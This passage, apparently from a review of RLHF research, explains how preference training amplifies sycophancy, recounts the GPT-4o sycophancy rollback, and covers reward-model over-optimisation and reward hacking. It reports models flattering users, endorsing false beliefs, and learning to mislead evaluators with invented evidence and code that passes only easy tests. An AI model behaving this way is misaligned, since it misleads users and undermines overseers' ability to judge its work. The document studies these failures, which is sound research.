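Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of that preference is reasonable, because it is often strongest where the user is right. The results from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own prompts, are worrying, though, because users favoured agreement most when they had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these datasets, so they couldn't test whether a model would learn to agree only when agreement is appropriate.

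### How training amplifies a small lean

Training against a reward model doesn't always increase sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy rose on the feedback and poetry tests during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. When they instead applied best-of-n sampling to an earlier model, using the same reward model, sycophancy fell on the poetry test and on a test in which the user suggests an answer.

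Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what decides the direction. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with it and 0 if the answer corrects it, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. The ideal policy from the first section multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's answers. The share of agreeing answers therefore changes by

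$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers, where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among the agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among the correcting ones. (Shapira and colleagues' β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so a larger β in their notation means stronger optimisation.) Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

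With weak optimisation, which means a large β, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change is then approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)}{\beta}$$

where r̄₁ and r̄₀ are the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. In this case it is enough to ask which kind of answer scores higher on average.

That difference comes from the labels. If labellers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds of a labeller choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Suppose that labellers choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, a lean of about the size that Sharma and colleagues found for the strongest features. The reward gap is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If every agreeing answer scores 0.2 more than every correcting one, the ideal policy agrees with the false belief this often:

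| β | Starting model agrees 20% of the time | Starting model agrees 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4% | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 64.9% | 0.73% |
| 0.02 | 99.98% | 95.7% |

In the second column, a slight lean turns into near-constant agreement, as in the earlier 60/40 example. In the third, a model that is confident in its answer is mostly safe because it almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with. This puts p(1 − p) close to zero, so there is very little to amplify. The last row shows that this protection depends on β, although Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence effectively eliminates the effect. With a small enough β, even a very rare answer can become the most likely one under the ideal policy, whereas best-of-16 could raise the 0.1% to at most 1.6%.

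Strong optimisation can also increase agreement even when agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose that all correcting answers score 1, while half of the agreeing ones score 0 and the other half 1.8, for an average of 0.9. Starting from 20% agreement, the ideal policy agrees 19.9% of the time under weak optimisation (β = 10) but 99.7% of the time under strong optimisation (β = 0.1). A few very persuasive wrong answers are enough to cause this, because strong optimisation shifts probability towards the highest-scoring answers, regardless of the average.

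The average win rate can also mislead in the other direction. An agreeing answer that wins 60% of the time against each of nine corrections, and only 1% of the time against a tenth, wins 54% of the time overall. But its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so weak optimisation would reduce agreement.

### How common is the reward gap?

To measure the gap, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

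They then separated these prompts from the rest and applied best-of-n with an ordinary supervised model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This is a good test of whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change, because they measured the gap on answers from a different model. But the 30–40% figure describes answers written on request, which the starting model might rarely produce unprompted. Correcting answers also scored higher on most prompts, which may explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy fall.

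It is less clear why labellers would favour agreement with a false belief. They may find an agreeable answer more supportive, or share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they are then judging their own misconceptions. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, but the three datasets also differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, InstructGPT's labellers were a safer source of feedback than chatbot users, because they mostly ranked answers to customers' prompts.

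### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest change to the reward that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees, where

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the 55/45 example, λ is 0.2 and exactly cancels the reward gap. In the example with a few persuasive wrong answers, λ is 0.73 for β = 0.1, even though answers that agree with the false belief score lower on average. Among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, but a single λ can keep agreement from increasing on average.

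The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the starting model already had. Developers must also know which prompts contain false beliefs and which answers endorse them. Someone may imply a belief through a leading question, and an answer may endorse it by leaving out an objection. A detector will miss some of these cases, and training may then favour the kinds of agreement it misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-n by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. No one has tested whether the minimal version preserves more of RLHF's benefits.

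### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The updated model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment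 and didn't publish results from training the model without each change, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. However, Shapira and colleagues expect this kind of feedback to be the most biased, because users rate replies to their own messages.

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI trusted the positive metrics over its testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

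An A/B test based on thumbs-up ratings was unlikely to catch this fault, because such ratings had also been part of the training reward. A model that had learned to win them by flattery would do well on the test too.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases and give more weight to expert testers. Problems with personality, reliability or deception could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and said it would announce even small updates.

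### Is preference training the main cause?

The GPT-4o episode suggests that training on approval can make a model more sycophantic, but sycophancy may start earlier in training. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, shares the user's opinions, and gives overly validating personal advice.

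In all nine combinations of model and test, the SFT version's sycophancy score was at least 92% as high as the score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase after SFT was in OLMo 3, which became 11.7 points more likely to share users' opinions during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage that used no preference data.

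This is strong evidence against blaming preference training alone, at least for small open models. It is weaker evidence about human labellers, because language models supplied many of the preference judgements for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Much of the SFT data also came from larger models that had been through preference training, so the small models could have copied a habit that began with human approval.

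The findings are compatible with the theory of Shapira and colleagues, which describes how training changes sycophancy, not where it starts. If the reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others, training can have little overall effect on sycophancy or even reduce it.

Another possibility is that models adopt users' claims for the same reason they use any other information in a prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when a seemingly reliable source contradicts the user, models more often agree with the source. They also still adopt claims from the prompt when they are no longer acting as the user's assistant. Approval-seeking alone would presumably produce neither behavior. If this account is right, training that reduces sycophancy may also make models less responsive to useful information.

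Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found a pattern that doesn't fit either account neatly. They tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions with right or wrong user opinions added. Every model was susceptible, and the effect depended on how confidently the user stated the opinion and whom the user attributed it to. Claims of expertise should persuade a model that weighs evidence, and authority over the model or social pressure should sway one that seeks approval, but none of these made much difference. Larger models were better at resisting wrong opinions, as one would expect if they were surer of the answers.

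AI judges can introduce similar pressure without any labellers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position, although the researchers hadn't mentioned sycophancy in their request. They then trained a 3B Llama model on scores from a judge that followed such instructions. Averaged over 20 values, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the judge emphasised the value, 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite, and 37.9% with neutral instructions. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it.

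### Sycophancy in 2026 models

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations with a simulated user who adapted to each reply and pressed for a particular answer. Each conversation had five user messages and five replies, and a language model judged whether the assistant had given in or offered undeserved praise. Sycophancy appeared in 26.2% of conversations with Grok 4.6, 27.4% with GPT-6 Astra and 64.4% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the other five models in between. About a third of the failures were severe. In 94% of cases, the failure the judge cited came after the first reply, so single-question tests would have missed most of them.

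These rates don't show how often the models flatter ordinary users, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. When choosing between two versions of a scenario, they preferred one that an existing model had failed.

Telling the models to prioritise accuracy reduced the rate to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Evidently the models can resist pressure but often don't unless asked. The instruction also made them colder. In a separate set of conversations, Gemini failed to respond properly to the user's feelings 41.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. A longer prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided this problem in the four models that received it, and still cut sycophancy by roughly half or more. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt to their own marking rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

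Giving a model personal information about the user can make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The users were synthetic and the profiles unusually direct, so a real chatbot's memory may have a smaller effect.

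### When wrong answers become more convincing

Flattery is often easy to spot, but training on approval can also hide mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people judge a model's answers less accurately after the model is trained with RLHF. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a different model of the same size wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

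The researchers first trained each model on examples and then with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they simulated one with a simple rule. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

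For the reading task, 35 people hired through Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged answers to 250 questions per task. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
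|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so reduced effort doesn't explain their errors. Nor do a few gullible people, since error rates rose for 71–90% of evaluators, depending on the setup.

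After RLHF, the reading model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and more plausible invented evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read but passed the kinds of tests that evaluators tended to write. In one example, the program generated after RLHF passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program generated before RLHF. Training can produce these results without any intention to deceive, because it only has to make approved answers more likely, whether or not they are right.

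Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from a reward that did not match correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

It is less clear how far the result applies to current models. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people could read in three minutes, and evaluators were already wrong about 40% of the time before RLHF. The 7B models were also too weak to solve many of the problems, so giving more convincing answers may have been the easiest way to earn reward. A much stronger model can often earn it by answering correctly, and developers now use verifiable rewards for maths and code. But the programming experiment shows the risk of relying on such rewards, because its reward came from tests that were too easy. The greatest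 remaining risk is probably in long answers on subjects such as law or history, which no program can mark and few users have time to check.

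## What happens when a reward model is optimised too far?

The models in the previous section learned to write answers that people wrongly approved of. Training can also fail when people judge answers correctly, because a reward model's predictions of their judgements are least reliable for answers unlike those labellers compared. Early in training, a higher predicted score usually means a better answer. If training continues long enough, the predicted score (the proxy reward) keeps rising while the quality it stands for (the gold reward) levels off or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

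Two years before InstructGPT, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). As they kept optimising against the same reward model, labellers liked the summaries better at first and then worse. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

### A reward model in place of people

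Tracing this curve precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, because researchers need new ones at every point along it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the labellers with a model. They kept InstructGPT's set-up and used its 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, so whichever answer that model scored higher counted as better by definition.

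The rest of the setup resembled ordinary RLHF. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on InstructGPT's example answers, wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The team trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these and kept the other 10,000 for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, all smaller than the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the proxies were smaller because a small proxy cannot fully capture a large gold model's preferences, just as no reward model can fully capture complex human preferences.

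The team then optimised the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model. Only the proxy influenced the policy. The gold scores measured how much of the apparent improvement was real, on a scale where the starting policy averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so they used its square root, d = √KL. The gold reward R followed a different formula for each method:

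$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes the early rise, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors offset it. The team fitted both to the results separately for each method. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty, which was zero in these runs.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

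$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

and the whole gain is gone at d = α/β. That is twice the distance to the peak, or four times the KL.

Take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2. The peak is at d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25, and the gold reward there is 1.25. The KL of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can also work out how many samples each point requires:

| Samples (n) | KL | Gold reward |
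|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

With these values, ten samples give 72% of the largest possible gain, and no one would draw enough samples to lose all of it. A worse reward model leaves less room for optimisation. If β is 0.4, the gain peaks at about 12 samples and is half as large.

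For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

The gain falls to zero at e times this distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. With α = 1 and β = 0.4 (again, invented values), the peak is at a KL of 20 and a gold reward of 1.8. Lowering β by a quarter, to 0.3, moves it to a KL of 106 and a gold reward of 3.1. The same change in the best-of-n formula would multiply the peak's KL by only 1.8.

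The formula for best-of-n sampling is better supported than the one for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then drew up to 60,000 samples, and it predicted the new results well. For reinforcement learning, they tested whether a curve fitted to the early part of a run also described the later part. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse or needed an extra coefficient.

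### What moves the peak?

Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimisation. As their size increased, β fell smoothly for both methods, and for reinforcement learning a single value of α fit every size. Gao and colleagues could therefore roughly predict the peak gold reward for a reward model of a given size.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655, so the variety of the data mattered much more than the amount of training.

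Policy size made surprisingly little difference to over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion one and had less to gain. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same, even though a larger policy might be expected to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. The team compared only two sizes, so this is a weak basis for predictions about much larger models.

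Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold reward and to over-optimise. A KL of 10 therefore represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. They look more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, stopping an unpenalised run early would have worked as well as using a KL penalty. Runs with different penalties all followed the same curve of gold reward against KL, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on it. At a given KL, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no measurable advantage in gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds for InstructGPT, OpenAI could have replaced the penalty with a shorter run.

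### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen, and Gao and colleagues matched them to the parts of their curves:

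| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | Part of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly luck | A reward model overrates some answers at random | Gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward (a lower α) |
| Extremal | A pattern that held for ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones | Longer answers are better up to a point, but the policy goes far beyond it | Gold reward levels off and falls (β) |
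| Causal | The measure tracks something that accompanies quality without producing it | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding adds no information | Similar to regressional |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals manipulates the measure | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones | None expected in these experiments |

The cobra story comes from colonial India and may not be true. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that can.

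Regressional error can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose that an answer's proxy score is its gold reward X plus unrelated noise Z, and that both are normally distributed around zero. Among answers with a proxy score of c, the average gold reward is

$$E[X \mid X + Z = c] = c\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, three quarters of every gain in score is real and the rest is luck. The policy then improves by less than its score does, but further optimisation always helps. The measured curves turn down, so this noise can't be the only cause. Gao and colleagues think the downturn is mostly due to extremal error, but that is an interpretation, as they didn't measure the four kinds of error separately.

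Noise can do more damage if very large errors are fairly common. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often extreme errors occur.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty may give no protection against a reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model overrates an answer by at least t with probability 1/t². An error of 1,000 or more then occurs once in a million answers. A policy that produces such answers once in a hundred raises its average reward by at least 10, at a KL of only about 0.08, but its typical answer is no better than before. With even larger errors, the same gain requires even less KL. If the probability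 is instead e⁻ᵗ, large errors are much rarer, and producing errors of 1,000 or more once in a hundred answers requires a KL of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues found that most of the score distributions from two open reward models were close to normal, so this kind of failure seems unlikely for them. They also prove that if extreme errors are rare and unrelated to quality, weakening the KL penalty lets quality rise without limit. Quality falls in Gao and colleagues' curves, so their proxies probably violated one of these conditions. They more likely violated the condition that errors are unrelated to quality, because a reward model presumably makes its mistakes on particular kinds of answer.

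### How much improvement can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but couldn't find a neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy's KL can be at most K, the attainable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Improvement is limited by the amount of data or by how far optimisation is allowed to move the policy, whichever is more restrictive. Past a certain point, increasing one achieves nothing without increasing the other.

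Their model is very simple. Every possible answer has a gold reward drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt. They prove that the gain Δ over the starting policy is at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

A standard inequality limits how much a policy can raise the average reward when its KL from the starting policy is at most K. If rewards are normally distributed under the starting policy, with standard deviation σ, the increase is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This is also a reason to expect gold reward to rise in proportion to d = √KL at first, as Gao and colleagues had found.

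M limits how well the policy can do because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answers, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log m) above average, which grows very slowly with m.

To show that a policy can get close to this ceiling, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and ranks the answers completely. The policy then draws about eᴷ of the suitable answers, as many as its KL limit allows, and gives the highest-ranked one. Since log √M is half of log M, the gain from M comparisons is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when M is large. Random label errors change the constants but not the form of the law.

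Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to produce gold labels and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of them. They then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

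A curve based on plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%. The two are hard to tell apart because √log M only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range, and the curves are nearly parallel. When the labels had no errors, √log M fitted the larger proxies better, and the difference was statistically significant. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The experiment therefore shows that returns to data diminish steeply, but gives weaker evidence for the exact formula.

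When data limits the gain, the gain grows with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling it requires four times the log M, which means M⁴ comparisons. Starting from 10,000 comparisons, that would take 10¹⁶, and a gain one tenth larger would take about 70,000. Under the log M curve, doubling the gain would take M² comparisons, or 100 million. The fourth power follows from the theory, not from the fitted curve, which also has a constant term.

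The theory probably underestimates how much a reward model can learn from each comparison. It treats the rewards of different answers as unrelated, but a real reward model that has learned to penalise invented facts can also penalise them in answers nobody compared. The theory also assumes that someone chooses all the pairs before seeing any labels, so it doesn't cover collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Finally, it describes only the best attainable result, and a policy that optimises an imperfect proxy past the limit may do worse, as Gao and colleagues' falling curves show.

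### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty weights. In place of a gold reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones in the dataset.

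With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the KL penalty was weak, quality often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model held up better and showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policy size hardly mattered. But in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so increasing the policy's size also increases the reward model's size.

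Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law. The rise and fall is therefore better established than either formula. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) fitted the same curve to DPO results on summaries, using a gold reward model instead of GPT-4 as the judge.

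Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the DPO loss, which depends only on the probabilities of answers in the dataset, a tiny part of what a model can write. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely at first. The dataset has two comparisons, one that favours A over B and one that favours B over A, and C never appears. The loss is then as low as possible whenever A and B are equally likely. It is therefore the same for a policy that gives A and B half the time each as for one that gives them 1% of the time each and C the other 98%.

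In a small simulation with a single comparison, the same thing happened during training. Probability moved from both answers in the dataset to sequences that had never appeared in it. The loss does not indicate when this is happening. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at predicting preferences had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries.

### Does retraining the reward model help?

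If a reward model fails on answers unlike its training data, an obvious response is to collect comparisons on the new answers, retrain it and continue. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the benefit. Suppose that k rounds each move the policy by d/k, that the distances add up, and that α and β stay the same. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

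The benefit of training a policy in k rounds instead of one is βd log k, where d is the distance. If each policy stopped at its own best distance, the one trained in k rounds would gain k times as much as the one trained in a single round. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes an experiment with four rounds of RLHF, in which a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced human judges. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model and then a policy. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxies had 70 million.

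Repeating the process helped. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once KL passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model stayed above that level. The best results came from training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds together. Some of that improvement must come from having 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, but using only the newest 1,000 also helped, so fresh answers are useful even without more data.

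However, the gains were much smaller than the formula predicts. They levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. The most reliable method was to restart from the supervised model in every round, whereas the formula assumes that each round continues from the last. Policies trained continuously across rounds over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, partly because their answers had become too uniform for further training to change much.

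Wolf and colleagues ran every round for 6,000 steps, long enough to over-optimise, whereas the formula splits one distance into short segments. Their experiment therefore doesn't test the prediction directly. The formula may still describe what happens when developers stop each round early.

Generating new answers during training doesn't help much if the judge stays the same. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, and at every step a language model that received no further training chose the better of two new stories. With one 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's rating by a larger gold model rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the gold model would prefer the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time. The policy finished slightly behind one trained with an untrained version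 of the same judge, which ended at 542.

That judge was quite accurate on a fixed test, agreeing with the gold model 83% of the time. Raychev and colleagues found that judges which reasoned before choosing were more accurate on this test than judges which answered at once, but usually produced worse policies. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the quick judge reached the higher peak. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, a developer who picked a reward model by test accuracy would often have picked the wrong one. Gao and colleagues had seen weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss are equally robust, but these results are evidence against extending that finding to other kinds of judge.

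Retraining the reward model could even entrench a mistake. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy's answers determine what the next reward model learns, an influence that ordinary training ignores. A policy that exploits a blind spot fills the new data with examples of it. In their simulations, training was most likely to fail this way when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, and a more capable reward model often avoided the problem.

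The evidence from language models is weaker. In comparisons judged by an AI, a 1-billion-parameter policy whose training accounted for this influence beat an ordinary one 55% of the time, excluding ties. This suggests the influence matters a little, but doesn't show that the ordinary policy got worse from round to round.

### Errors that a gold model cannot reveal

Except for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, all of these curves use a model as the final judge, so they can measure how far the proxy departs from the labels but not how well the labels reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their gold model learned from InstructGPT's labellers. If those labellers overlooked confident mistakes, the gold model probably rewards them, and a policy that learns to make such mistakes will score higher on both the proxy and the gold model.

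An example from the paper shows how odd a gold score can be. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 samples, the answer the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. Out of 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes as a "structural vulnerability", which got 0.55. By the gold standard, heavy optimisation had improved the answer. Averages are more trustworthy than scores for single questions, which are erratic, but averaging doesn't remove an error that affects all the labels.

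Gold and proxy models can also share errors from pretraining. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit some of their values from the model they were built on. Gao and colleagues used only models from the GPT-3 family, and Raychev and colleagues used only Qwen3 models. Shared errors would make a proxy look more reliable than it would be against real people. Aouad and colleagues' test is less exposed to this problem because its gold model was based on Llama and its proxies on Qwen.

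Gao and colleagues' labels were also unrealistically clean, because they always favoured the answer with the higher score from the gold model, whereas InstructGPT's labellers often disagreed with each other. A proxy learns less from each noisy label, so the gold reward might peak earlier with human labellers than it does in these curves.

Detecting errors that the labels share requires checking answers against something other than the labels. Wen and colleagues could do this because their questions had known answers. A gold model trained on their evaluators' approval would not have revealed that RLHF had barely improved accuracy.

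## What do models exploit in a learned reward, and what reduces it?

When a predicted score drifts from quality, as in the previous section's curves, the change in the answers is often superficial, such as more words or more bold text. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining reward through features that don't improve an answer. Models learn such features quickly because a bulleted list is much easier to produce than a correct answer to a hard question.

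### Longer answers

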